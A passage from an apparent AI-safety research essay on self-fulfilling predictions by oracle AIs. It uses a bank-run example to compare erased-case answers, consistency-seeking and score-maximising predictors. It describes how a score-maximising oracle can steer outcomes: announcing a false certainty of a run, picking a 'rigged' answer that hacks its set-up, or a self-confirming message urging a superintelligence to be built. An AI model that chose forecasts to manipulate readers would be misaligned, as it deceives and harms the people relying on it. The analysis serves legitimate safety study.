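Suppose the newspaper's editor understands that 0.3 refers to an unread month and wants a figure for the actual one. Knowing f, the editor calculates that printing 0.3 would lower the chance of a run to 0.246, and decides to print 0.246 instead. But 0.246 is the chance when the paper prints 0.3. Printing 0.246 lowers the chance to 0.195. Further corrections give 0.155, 0.127 and 0.112, approaching 0.1.

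The editor can do this without knowing f by asking the oracle "what is the chance of a run if we print 0.3 and nobody sees this reply?", then asking the same question about 0.246, and so on. If the oracle can predict how depositors react to a printed figure, every reply is an honest erased-case answer to the question asked. Each reply gives the editor one value of f, which the editor uses to carry out the fixed-point iteration.

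With the fictional companies, this procedure leaves users no real choice, because they approach 10.5 from any starting figure. Starting from 6, for example, they get 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53. With the bank, the outcome depends on the starting figure. An editor who starts from 0.3 ends up at 0.1, but one who starts by asking what would happen if the paper printed 0.7 ends up at 0.9, with the same oracle and the same depositors. The choice between these outcomes is therefore made by whoever picks the starting figure and decides when to stop, rather than by the oracle.

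Heitzig treats the erased-case figure as the natural place to start searching for a self-fulfilling prediction. In one of his examples, a founder asks an oracle about her startup's chances, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Without an answer, the chance of success is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 lowers it to about 0.31, and repeated correction lowers it to 0.1, although an announcement of 0.9 would also have come true. Heitzig thinks it right to leave out 0.9 when reporting where such a search leads, because somebody who honestly starts from 0.4 will never reach it. That convention is reasonable, but it can't be justified by accuracy, since 0.1 and 0.9 are equally accurate once announced. If a human editor chooses the starting point, people can at least see the choice and object to it, though an editor betting against the bank's shares could abuse it.

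Users may want to know beforehand how much publication matters. Armstrong proposes asking a predictor for two predictions, one that assumes erasure and one that doesn't, and using the difference to measure how manipulative the prediction could be. For the companies, the two predictions are b and 1.75b. For the bank, the prediction that doesn't assume erasure could be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the measured influence could be −0.2, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which one the predictor gives. A difference of zero wouldn't show that depositors ignore forecasts. If both predictions were 0.1, publishing 0.9 would still make a run likely. An oracle trained on erased episodes also gets no practice at predicting what happens when people read its answers. Comparing b with f(b), the expected result of publishing b, gives a measure that doesn't depend on which fixed point the predictor chooses, but it also requires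 a predictor that can predict how readers will respond.

### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone who has read the answer knows that this premise is false, and knew when asking that it would be. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs the chance of a run now that the forecast is in the newspaper, but 0.3 is the chance if nobody had read it.

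Armstrong defends the erased-case answer on the grounds that it at least has a clear meaning, namely what would have happened if we had not seen the prediction. Readers told only that a forecast is self-confirming have little idea what its value will be unless they understand in detail how the world reacts. They would also learn little from it about whether the bank is sound, since 0.1 and 0.9 would both come true. The erased-case answer of 0.3 gives them some information about the bank's soundness. There is also only one such answer, so the oracle has nothing to choose between.

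Publishing the erased-case answer can't make it false, as long as readers take it as a statement about months in which no one reads the answer. Zezulka and Genin defend their paired forecasts in a similar way. They argue that announcing the forecasts changes what people decide, and so what actually happens, but not what would have followed from each decision. They have to assume that last part, since doctors could grow complacent about a patient with a good forecast, or a patient who overhears a bad one could respond less well to treatment. Erased-case answers don't require this assumption, because no one reads the answer in an erased episode.

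They also argue against insisting on accuracy after publication. If a forecaster predicts low risk for the pneumonia patients with asthma, the patients are sent home and do badly, whereas if it predicts high risk, they get intensive care and recover. Only a prediction of moderate risk comes true, because it leads to moderate care and middling results. A forecaster determined to be right would therefore predict moderate risk, even though the patients would do better after a high-risk prediction that their recovery would contradict.

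Heitzig's objection is correct, and it is serious for the depositor, whose best decision depends on how everyone else reacts to the forecast. It matters much less for a bank supervisor who reads the figure in private and is deciding whether to step in. The supervisor wants to know what will happen if things go on as they would have without the oracle, and 0.3 is the answer to that question.

### Questions for which the gap is harmless

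If people's reactions can't affect the outcome, as with the weather, the erased-case answer is just as accurate when people read it. Even Heitzig's alternative, which is to report a set of probabilities, then gives the ordinary single probability.

The gap may also not affect the part of the answer that people need. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether the oracle replies or leaves a blank. For such a question, an oracle whose answers people always see gives the same answer as a counterfactual one. In a related example using their company figures, users ask which company will make the largest profit, and the oracle names one and publishes its erased-case profit. It names company 1, with a profit of 25. Publication raises that to 32.5, so the number is wrong but the company still comes first. An oracle with more freedom over which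 company to name could make any of the first six companies come first in this way, since even the sixth would rise from 20 to 26, above the 25 that company 1 earns when the oracle doesn't name it.

When a prediction is a warning, people want the outcome to differ from it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks hopes its predictions will become self-negating prophecies. If a dam operator reads that the reservoir has a 40 percent chance of overflowing and lowers the water in time, the forecast no longer holds, which is the result the operator wanted.

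Users can also ask about the world in which nobody reads the answer. Armstrong offered prize money for good questions in *Contest*, which includes an example about funding research teams. The users commit that, if they do not see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work by having it report what people would have produced themselves. Once users have read the result, they may never do the work, which makes the prediction false and saves them the effort.

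How useful such answers are depends on how far the imagined world is from the real one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle that describes a world with no AI systems. It might still pass on good research from that world, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI, because people there would have no reason to devise them. Erasing a single answer is normally a far smaller change, but it is a large one when the outcome consists mostly of people's reactions to the forecast, as with bank runs. A smooth reaction function can have several fixed points, or self-fulfilling answers, only if its slope reaches 1 somewhere, meaning that the outcome shifts as much as the forecast does. So the questions on which readers most need something better than the erased-case answer often have several self-fulfilling answers to choose from.

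## Which fixed point does a predictor reach if it only seeks consistency?

Suppose training has left the newspaper with an oracle that forecasts actual events and can predict how depositors react to what they read. When it expects the paper to print its answer, it adjusts the answer until it matches its forecast of what will happen. It never chooses an answer for its effect on depositors. Three answers are consistent in this way, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and seeking consistency alone doesn't favour any of them. Which one the oracle reaches depends on how it searches.

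### Performative stability and the stop-gradient

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Perdomo and Zrnic, introduced a condition that captures this kind of consistency. For a single probability, a forecast p* is performatively stable if

p* = argmax S(p, f(p*)),

where argmax means the value of p that gives the highest expected score. Announce p*, let people react, and then hold the resulting probability f(p*) still while asking which report would have scored best against it. If the best report is p* itself, the forecast is stable. A score-maximising predictor solves a different problem, argmax S(p, f(p)), in which the true probability moves as the report moves.

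Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Such a rule makes the true probability the unique best report. Here that probability is f(p*), which doesn't change as the report p varies. So p* is the best report, and therefore stable, exactly when f(p*) = p*.

All three of the bank's fixed points pass this test equally well, even though the expected quadratic score is 0.82 at 0.1 and at 0.9 but only 0.52 at 0.6.

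Machine-learning systems usually improve an answer by following a gradient, which measures how fast the score rises as the answer changes. For the quadratic score, the gradient of S(p, f(p)) is

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) · f′(p).

The term 4(f(p) − p) is the gain from moving the report closer to the true probability. The term (4p − 2) · f′(p) is the gain from using the report to move the true probability towards 0 or 1, where outcomes are easier to predict. At the fixed point 0.1 this second term equals −0.64, so a score-maximising predictor would forecast less than 0.1.

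A stop-gradient is a software instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing a gradient. Applied to f(p), it removes the part of the gradient that rewards influence and leaves 4(f(p) − p), which is zero only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson, in a post that contributed to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, show that other smooth proper rules give the same expression with a different multiplier in place of 4. They suggest that a model trained on historical data might behave this way without being programmed to. It could learn an accurate picture of the world and learn to match its predictions to that picture, but not learn to influence the world through its predictions, because doing so would not have helped it on the historical data.

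### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson also describe consistency-seeking as a game between two parts of an oracle. The reporting part chooses the forecast p and receives the score S(p, q). The believing part chooses q, its estimate of the true probability, and receives −½(f(p) − q)², so it does best by correctly estimating the probability that results once people read p. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The believing part's best choice is q = f(p) and the reporting part's is p = q, so every equilibrium is a fixed point of f. If the reporting part had chosen 0.3 and the believing part 0.246, the reporting part could raise its score by moving to 0.246, and the believing part could then raise its own by changing q.

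The two parts have to choose simultaneously. If the reporting part moved first, knowing that the belief would follow, it would choose p to maximise S(p, f(p)) and would be a score-maximiser again. Treutlein and Hudson don't insist that a trained network contains two such parts.

A single agent can reach the same result if it follows causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best causal consequences and treats everything the act doesn't cause as given. Suppose the oracle regards the chance of a run as already settled and its own choice of forecast as only evidence about that chance. Leaning towards 0.3 is then evidence that the chance is 0.246, which makes 0.246 the better report. Leaning towards 0.246 is evidence for 0.195, and so on. A decision is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who knows it is about to take it, and only fixed points are ratifiable here.

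In this story, the oracle's belief is false, because printing the forecast does cause withdrawals. An ordinary causal decision theorist who knew that readers act on what newspapers print would take that influence into account and might well exploit it. The argument therefore depends on the narrower theory that *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls "lonely", in which the agent overlooks any influence it has through other agents.

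### Repeated correction

Deliberation can stop at an equilibrium, but which one it reaches depends on the procedure. The simplest procedure is to replace the prediction p with f(p) repeatedly, as the newspaper's editor did with the oracle's replies. A consistency-seeking oracle can do this internally before it answers. It would have to, because episodes in which its answer is read give it no training signal, so it can't learn the correction from them.

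The bank forecast falls from 0.3 to 0.1, as it did for the editor. If it starts at 0.65, it rises to 0.660, 0.672 and then 0.687, and takes sixteen rounds to get within 0.01 of 0.9. Every starting point below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and every one above it leads to 0.9, so these two ranges are the basins of attraction of the two stable fixed points.

The result also depends on how many rounds the predictor runs. If it starts from 0.65 and stops after three rounds, it announces 0.687, and the true probability becomes 0.703. A reader would hardly notice the error of 0.016, but the forecast is still more than 0.2 below the fixed point it was approaching.

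A more cautious predictor moves only part of the way each time:

p becomes p + λ(f(p) − p).

With the quadratic score, a gradient step with a stop-gradient changes the prediction p by λ(f(p) − p), where λ is four times the learning rate. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain procedure. Near a fixed point where f has slope s, each round multiplies a small error by about 1 − λ(1 − s). If s is below 1, a small enough λ keeps this multiplier between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks toward zero. Treutlein and Hudson prove the corresponding result for smooth, strictly proper rules with positive curvature at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues extend it to forecasts over several outcomes, but they require a stricter limit on how strongly the world reacts to the forecast.

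The plain procedure also needs s to be above −1 to converge. Suppose the probability of a jam on a road is 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1, so s is −1.5. The only correct forecast is 0.5. Starting from 0.52, plain correction gives 0.47, 0.545, 0.433, 0.601, 0.348, 0.728 and 0.158, then hits 1 and alternates between 0 and 1, with each forecast the opposite of what happens. With λ = 0.5, the same start gives 0.495 and then 0.501. No positive λ helps when s is greater than 1, so neither procedure reaches the bank's 0.6 unless it starts there.

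### Other ways of searching

A predictor that extrapolates from its corrections can reach the fixed point quickly even when the feedback strength is 0.6. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies repeated correction when the outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the forecast and a part proportional to it. It shows that two consecutive corrections are enough to identify the feedback strength and calculate the fixed point. The fictional companies in the profit experiment fit this description, with a profit of 0.7b + 0.6p. For the company that starts from a forecast of 6, the corrected forecasts are 7.8 and 8.88. The changes are 1.8 and 1.08, a ratio of 0.6, so the changes form a geometric series and the forecast converges to 6 + 1.8/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5. After the second correction, the predictor can therefore forecast 10.5 directly.

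In the bank example, the shortcut leads to a different fixed point. Plain correction from 0.55 gives 0.538, then 0.523, and continues down to 0.1. The successive changes grow by a factor of about 1.244, so the same formula gives 0.55 − 0.0118/(1 − 1.244), or about 0.598. Repeating the shortcut from there converges to 0.6. Two predictors with the same beliefs about depositors, the same starting guess and the same indifference to consequences would therefore forecast 0.1 and 0.6 if only the second used the shortcut.

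Hardt's main proposal for handling strong feedback is regularisation, in the form of a penalty on large forecasts. With a penalty of strength δ, repeated correction converges if the feedback coefficient is smaller in absolute value than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty always ensures convergence. The penalty keeps the forecasts in the right proportions to one another but changes their level. For the company with an erased-case profit of 6, a penalty of δ = 0.3 moves the forecast on which the process settles from 10.5 to 6, although announcing 6 produces a profit of 7.8. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such penalties undesirable for oracles because they make the scoring rule improper even where forecasts have no influence. With δ = 0.3, a forecaster who believed that rain had a 50 percent chance would report about 38 percent.

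The known guarantees of convergence are weakest when there is more than one fixed point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the standard theorem, which says that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is well behaved and the world reacts weakly enough to the prediction. The theorem guarantees nothing otherwise. The bank falls just outside it because the slope of its reaction reaches 1.245, which is slightly too steep. Correction still converges in the bank's case, but it can reach either of two fixed points.

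For a single probability, a fixed point is always easy to find when f is continuous, because the predictor can repeatedly halve an interval and keep the half in which f(p) − p changes sign. This leads to 0.1 from the interval 0 to 1, and to 0.6 from the interval 0.5 to 0.7. Forecasts with many components can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the reaction is slightly too strong for the standard theorem, finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Still, an oracle forecasting runs at several hundred interconnected banks might run out of computing time before it found a stable point.

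Some learners never settle on one forecast. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study mixtures of models, which can be stable even when no single model is. Their result concerns "no-regret" learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single forecast in hindsight, judged on the same outcomes. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), an even mixture of such a learner's past forecasts is approximately stable for any reaction function, though high precision may require publishing very many forecasts.

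The earlier deposit guarantee example has no fixed point. A learner that took small steps there would hover around 0.5 and arrive at the mixture of forecasts already described, which is right only on average. Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter measure of regret, which compares the learner with an expert who knows how the world will react to the forecast just announced. Under their conditions, low regret by this measure means that the gap between each forecast and the probability it leads to is small on average. Even then, the learner may keep switching forecasts, for instance between 0.1 and 0.9 from one month to the next.

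### Predicting a copy that predicts a copy

A predictor's model of the world can also lead to repeated correction, even if the predictor isn't deliberately seeking consistency. The consequence-blind oracle described earlier models the newspaper's computer without recognising it as itself, so it predicts a copy that is predicting a further copy. With unlimited computing power, it would have to solve p = f(p) for the whole chain at once, and all three fixed points are solutions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this as worrying, because nobody knows which solution the oracle will give, but possibly safer than having it select one to serve an objective.

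The chain can also end at a default, a number d that the oracle assumes the last copy prints. The oracle's answer is then f applied to d once for each level of the chain. With a default of 0.5, one level gives 0.476, two give 0.446, five give 0.317 and ten give 0.116. With a default of 0.65, ten levels give 0.827. So a more powerful version of the same oracle that can follow the chain further could publish a very different forecast without having learned anything new about the bank.

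*Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers introducing such a cut-off deliberately. Designers would replace every reference to the oracle's own predictions with either a prior (a fixed probability distribution over what it might say) or the output of a simpler oracle. A prior that treats all forecasts from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives the bank a forecast of about 0.49. If the simpler oracle is an old statistical model that outputs 0.2, the new oracle reports 0.158. This approach looks relatively safe because the answer is unique and the oracle has no fixed point to search for. However, the forecast becomes slightly wrong once people read it, and someone still has to choose the prior or the simpler oracle.

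### Armstrong's four oracles

Armstrong compared four designs in a simulation where the consistent answers differ greatly in quality. On each turn, the oracle outputs a number x between −5 and 5. An outcome y then follows from a normal distribution with mean

- 2x + 2 if x is at most −1,
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1,
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1.

The standard deviation of y is 0 for x below −2.5, 1 from there up to x = 1, and equal to x beyond that. The loss is the squared difference between x and y. The two ordinary fixed points are x = −2 and x = 4. At x = −2 the slope is 2, so the point is unstable, and the expected loss is 1. At x = 4 the slope is about −0.83, so the point is stable, but the standard deviation there is 4, which makes the expected loss 16. The lowest legitimate loss is 0.25, at x = −2.5, which is not a fixed point. Armstrong also added a rigged answer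 with zero loss in a tiny region around x = 2.5, to represent an output that hacks the set-up or tricks the people using it.

One oracle ignores its own influence. It starts from a random number and then, for 10,000 turns, outputs the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Each new outcome shifts the average less than the one before, so this amounts to repeated correction with ever smaller steps. In 69.3 percent of 1,000 runs it converged to 4, the fixed point with by far the higher loss. In the other 30.7 percent it fell to −5, the bottom of the range, and stayed there, although the average outcome at that point is −8. The starting points alone would give a similar split, because a uniformly random start has a 30 percent chance of falling below the unstable point at −2. The oracle's loss was higher after it had converged than in the early turns.

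Two of the oracles maximise their score rather than seek consistency. They test possible answers, taking into account that their predictions affect the outcome, and keep the best. With the 11 whole numbers to choose from, the oracle spent 1,000 turns trying them, then spent the remaining 9,000 giving the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3 percent of runs and −3 in 49.7 percent. Both have an expected loss of 1, although −3 isn't self-fulfilling, since announcing it gives an average outcome of −4. With 101 options, spaced 0.1 apart, the oracle found the rigged answer at 2.5 and gave only that answer from then on.

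The remaining design is the erasure-trained oracle. On one turn in ten, chosen at random, an erasure replaces its output with 0 before the output can affect anything, and the oracle averages the outcomes of those turns only. It converged quickly to 1, the mean outcome when x = 0. Training did not favor the rigged answer, 2.5, because an erased answer cannot affect the outcome.

| Design | Settles on | Average outcome if announced | Expected loss if announced |
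|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all past outcomes | 4 (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 16 |
| | −5 (30.7%) | −8 | 9 |
| Tests 11 answers | −2 (50.3%) | −2 | 1 |
| | −3 (49.7%) | −4 | 1 |
| Tests 101 answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Averages erased turns only | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The averaging oracle is the closest of the four to a predictor that seeks only consistency. It avoided the rigged answer because it has no tendency to seek low loss, but for the same reason it avoided the better fixed point at −2. If the erasure-trained oracle started from its answer of 1 and kept correcting it for readers' reactions, its answer would move to 2, 3.67, 4.22 and 3.79 before also settling at 4.

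Averaging oracles can also develop superstitions. In another of Armstrong's examples, the reaction function has two stable fixed points, and the oracle's early data happen to lie near one in even hours and near the other in odd hours. The oracle may learn to use the hour as a predictor and give a different forecast for each. Both forecasts then come true, which confirms the pattern. An oracle for the bank could similarly learn to predict 0.1 in some months and 0.9 in others based on an irrelevant detail in its input.

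### Is an arbitrary choice a safe one?

Treutlein and Hudson prefer consistency-seeking oracles to score-maximising ones because consistency-seeking oracles give honest forecasts, so people can rely on them and can try to ask only questions that have a single, harmless fixed point. These oracles also don't choose among fixed points to serve a goal that people may not share. Treutlein and Hudson still think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence, because the search for a fixed point may itself make outcomes worse.

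*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a further reason for optimism, which is that an oracle affects the world through people's reactions, and people who read that their plans will end badly will usually change them. Forecasts of disaster therefore tend to undermine themselves, and the forecasts that still come true after being read tend to look good to their readers. The post makes an exception for harmful actions that are individually rational, such as selling shares after reading a forecast that prices will fall. Bank runs fit this exception, because a depositor who reads a forecast of 0.9 may hate the prospect of a run and still be wise to withdraw.

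The risk of a run on the bank depends on the predictor's starting guess. If that guess were uniformly random and the predictor kept correcting it until it stopped changing, it would announce 0.1 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4. The overall chance of a run would then be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 if the paper had printed nothing. Starting from 0.3 would always lead to 0.1. But the starting guess may be neither 0.3 nor random. An oracle whose habits of reasoning put its first guess above 0.6 would announce 0.9 for every bank of this kind, with no announcements of 0.1 to offset the harm.

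A self-fulfilling forecast can also be far from anything that would have happened without it. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to go up to £2,000,000, but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. If the donor then gives £1 less than predicted, the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor gives £1 more, it is £2,000,000. These results don't depend on the original cheque or on the size of the adjustment, which could be a penny. A predictor that started at £1,000,000 and corrected its forecast step by step would need a million rounds to reach £0, and would be wrong by only £1 each time.

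*Predicting perverse donors* acknowledges that most real outcomes are less sensitive than this, unless the forecast gives people a new idea. It gives the example of a company owner with a yearly profit of $100,000 who asks an AI to predict next year's. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes that the AI has foreseen some terrible problem and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the answer is ten million, the owner looks for a project that could earn that much and risks everything on it. A more exotic answer is £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell "SUPERINT" when converted to letters. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then makes sure that the profit matches. An oracle could give this answer because it is self-confirming, without aiming to have a superintelligence built.

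Whether a consistency-seeker would find such an answer depends again on how it searches. A predictor that improves its answer by small corrections would almost certainly miss it, because changing a few digits destroys the message and so almost no neighbouring forecast leads towards it. Armstrong once took some comfort from this but later withdrew the argument because he came to believe that there are smoother routes to manipulation. A more capable predictor might not need a route, since it could generate unusual candidates, work out how readers would respond to each, and stop at the first one that would come true.

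## When does choosing among fixed points amount to steering outcomes?

Steering means selecting an answer because of the outcome it brings about. A predictor that stops at the first answer that would come true may stop at a harmful one, but it isn't steering, because the harm doesn't affect where it stops. The two can look the same from outside. In both cases, the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.9, depositors withdraw their money, and the forecast proves accurate.

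A record of successful forecasts doesn't show whether an oracle is steering outcomes. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its prediction method never changed. The improvement came when it consistently predicted two boxes, because people adapted to the prediction. The forecasts helped bring about the choices they described, but the system hadn't selected them for that effect.

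### A test for steering

One way to separate the cases is to hold the reaction function fixed and change only what the oracle gains from each outcome. If the answer changes, the outcome's value to the oracle was influencing the answer.

Suppose the bank's oracle keeps its quadratic score but also receives a bonus of 0.1 in every month without a run, whatever it forecast. Depositors don't know about the bonus, so f doesn't change. For any fixed chance of a run, the expected bonus is the same for every forecast, so the score is still strictly proper and the best answer in an erased month is still 0.3. Only an oracle that takes its influence on depositors into account has a reason to change its forecast to earn the bonus more often.

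The erased-case answer passes this test because 0.3 depends on neither the bonus nor f. Repeated correction also passes, since it uses only f and a starting guess. Starting from 0.7, it reaches 0.9 with or without the bonus, and a prediction of 0.9 makes a run very likely. A predictor that ends its chain of copies at a default number passes too. Replacing the whole scoring rule would be a less clean test than adding a bonus, because it could change the size of the correction steps, and large steps can move a predictor into a different basin of attraction without any steering.

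*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A consistency-seeking oracle seems to qualify, because its answer changes whenever depositors' reactions change. The steering test is narrower, since it keeps those reactions fixed and varies only the stakes.

Heitzig would not be satisfied with a pass, because he regards any rule for picking among self-fulfilling answers as discretion, which a capable system could learn to use to bring about outcomes it likes. This is a fair warning about what a rule might become, but a starting guess fixed in advance differs from a preference and needs a different remedy.

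The test also has to apply to the oracle's developers. Suppose they make ten consistency-seeking oracles with different starting guesses, publish forecasts from all of them, and keep the one whose published forecasts scored best. Each oracle passes the test, but the selection among them fails it, because a bonus for quiet months would change which oracle the developers keep. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rules out this kind of selection for its own predictor by forbidding developers to choose among saved versions based on their errors after deployment.

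A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. An oracle might favour bank runs for their own sake, and a bonus too small to outweigh that preference would not change its answer.

### The best-scoring forecast for the bank

An oracle might choose the forecast with the highest expected score, taking into account the forecast's effect on depositors. The performative prediction literature calls such a forecast "performatively optimal". The figures below are new calculations using the reaction function of Oesterheld and colleagues, not results from their paper.

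With the quadratic score, the expected score of announcing p can be split into two parts. Writing q for the resulting probability f(p),

S(p, q) = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms together give the score an honest forecaster would expect when the true probability is q. Their sum is lowest at q = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1, where the outcome is certain. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero at a fixed point, so the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 each score 0.82, and the one at 0.6 scores 0.52.

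Announcing 1.0 does better than any of them. It makes the chance of a run

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

An honest forecaster facing that probability would score 0.898. Overstating it by 0.054 lowers the score by only 0.006, to 0.892, and no other forecast from 0 to 1 scores as high. The best-scoring forecast therefore nearly guarantees the run, but it is also false, because about one month in eighteen passes without a run after the newspaper has declared one certain.

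Among low forecasts, the best is about 0.03, which makes a run 8.2 percent likely and gets a score of 0.844. The alarming forecast scores higher only because these depositors can be frightened more reliably than they can be reassured. Announcing 1.0 leaves a 5.4 percent chance of no run, while announcing 0 leaves an 8.1 percent chance of a run.

The logarithmic score gives a similar result without the false certainty. Under this score, a forecaster who announces 1.0 loses infinitely much if there is no run, so the forecast with the best expected score is about 0.97. The chance of a run is then about 0.94, and the expected score is −0.252, compared with −0.325 for announcing 0.9.

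Adding the bonus for quiet months to the quadratic score reverses the choice. Announcing 1.0 now scores 0.897, and announcing 0.03 scores 0.936. The bonus also breaks the tie between 0.1 and 0.9 for an oracle that considers only fixed points and picks whichever scores best.

| Selection rule | Answer without bonus | Answer with bonus | Chance of a run, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased-case answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 24.6%, 24.6% |
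| Repeated correction from 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90%, 90% |
| Best-scoring fixed point | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% or 90%, 10% |
| Best-scoring forecast | 1.0 | 0.03 | 94.6%, 8.2% |

A bonus worth about a tenth of the score thus turns a near-certain run into an unlikely one. Any feature of the scoring that happens to give one outcome a higher score has the same effect, even if nobody intended it, and it would not show up in the erased months.

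The table assumes that the oracle compares all possible forecasts. If it instead improved its score in small steps, it would go to 0.03 from any start below about 0.52 and to 1.0 from any start above that. From a start of 0.3, the bonus would shift its answer only from 0.031 to 0.030. This oracle does steer, but a tester could easily miss so small a shift.

### How general is the problem?

The bank has three fixed points, but a score-maximising oracle can be dishonest even when there is only one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with that single fixed point for which some other forecast scores higher. The reaction can even be mild enough to satisfy Banach's condition.

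Their proof starts from a case in which the probability of the outcome always matches the oracle's forecast, so every forecast is a fixed point. Honest forecasts of different probabilities get different scores, so some p′ scores higher than the given p*. If people's reaction instead shifts the probability very slightly from the forecast towards p*, only p* remains a fixed point, but the scores barely change, so p′ still scores higher than p*.

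Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.85p + 0.09. The only fixed point, and so the only correct forecast, is 0.6, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 1.0 makes the event 94 percent likely and has an expected score of 0.88. Restricting an oracle to questions with one harmless fixed point is therefore a safeguard only if the oracle reports fixed points.

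They also show that such cases are the rule. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. The reason is visible in the gradient of the quadratic score given earlier,

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) · f′(p).

At an optimum between 0 and 1, this derivative must be zero. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the second must be zero too. That requires either p = 0.5 or a reaction function that happens to be flat at that point. The theorem doesn't apply to weather forecasts because their reaction function is flat everywhere.

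The oracle has no incentive to steer the fictional companies' profits, for another reason. Those profits follow exactly from the forecast, so announcing 1.75b already gives zero error and no other forecast could do better. Steering reduces an oracle's error only when the outcome would otherwise remain uncertain.

#### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues bound the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability:

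|p − f(p)| ≤ L_f · L_G / γ.

Here L_f is the greatest steepness of the reaction function. The expected score of an honest forecast is G(p) = S(p, p), with greatest steepness L_G and smallest curvature γ. A weak reaction limits how much the oracle can gain by influencing people, and a strongly curved G increases how much score it loses by misreporting. For a single probability under the quadratic score, L_G is 2 and γ is 4, so the error is at most half of L_f. For the logarithmic score, a version of the bound that applies at each forecast separately limits the error to about 0.22 times L_f.

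These limits are loose for the bank, where half of L_f is 0.62 but the actual error is 0.054. They can also be exact, as when f(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is then 0.5, but every forecast from 0 to 1 gets an expected quadratic score of exactly 0.5. An oracle could therefore announce that the event is certain, when the announcement makes it only 75 percent likely, without lowering its expected score.

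In simulations with straight-line reactions and two outcomes, the bounds were tight for slopes up to 0.5. Another set of simulations used 1,000 random reactions to forecasts over five outcomes, and 948 of those runs finished in time. With the five probabilities treated as coordinates, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities it produced was 0.100, and in a quarter of the runs it was more than 0.138. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.152. Errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. These are toy reactions, so the results show that the effect need not be tiny, but they can't be used to predict its size for real readers.

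With two outcomes, the errors shrink again at slopes above 0.5, but as the oracle's influence grows, its accuracy becomes a poorer guide to whether it is steering. Suppose the only fixed point is 0.6 and the slope is 0.95. The best forecast under the quadratic score is 1.0, which makes the event's probability 0.98. A reader would see an almost perfect forecaster, although the forecast is 0.4 away from the only one that is exactly right.

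#### Can a better score fix it?

For two outcomes, designers can make the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use scoring rules in which the slope of G grows exponentially, as e^(Kp). The error of any best-scoring forecast is then at most L_f/K, so a larger K forces the oracle closer to a fixed point.

However, such a score has very uneven stakes. Keeping the bank's error below 0.01 this way takes a K of about 125. A small misreport near 2/3 would then be penalized about a billion times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. Training on such a score would give a model almost no incentive to be accurate about probabilities where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that achieves such guarantees has stakes that vary exponentially.

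For three or more outcomes, even this solution fails. No proper scoring rule can bring the error below a certain minimum for all reactions of a given strength, and that minimum shrinks only in proportion to the strength.

An exponential score also rewards the choice among fixed points as strongly as before. With K at 125, the best forecast for the bank is about 0.91. With the mirror-image score, which uses e^(K(1 − p)), it is about 0.095. Both scores are strictly proper, keep the error below 0.01, and make 0.3 the best answer in erased months. Designers who compared them on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either, but their choice would determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

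### The pull towards predictable outcomes

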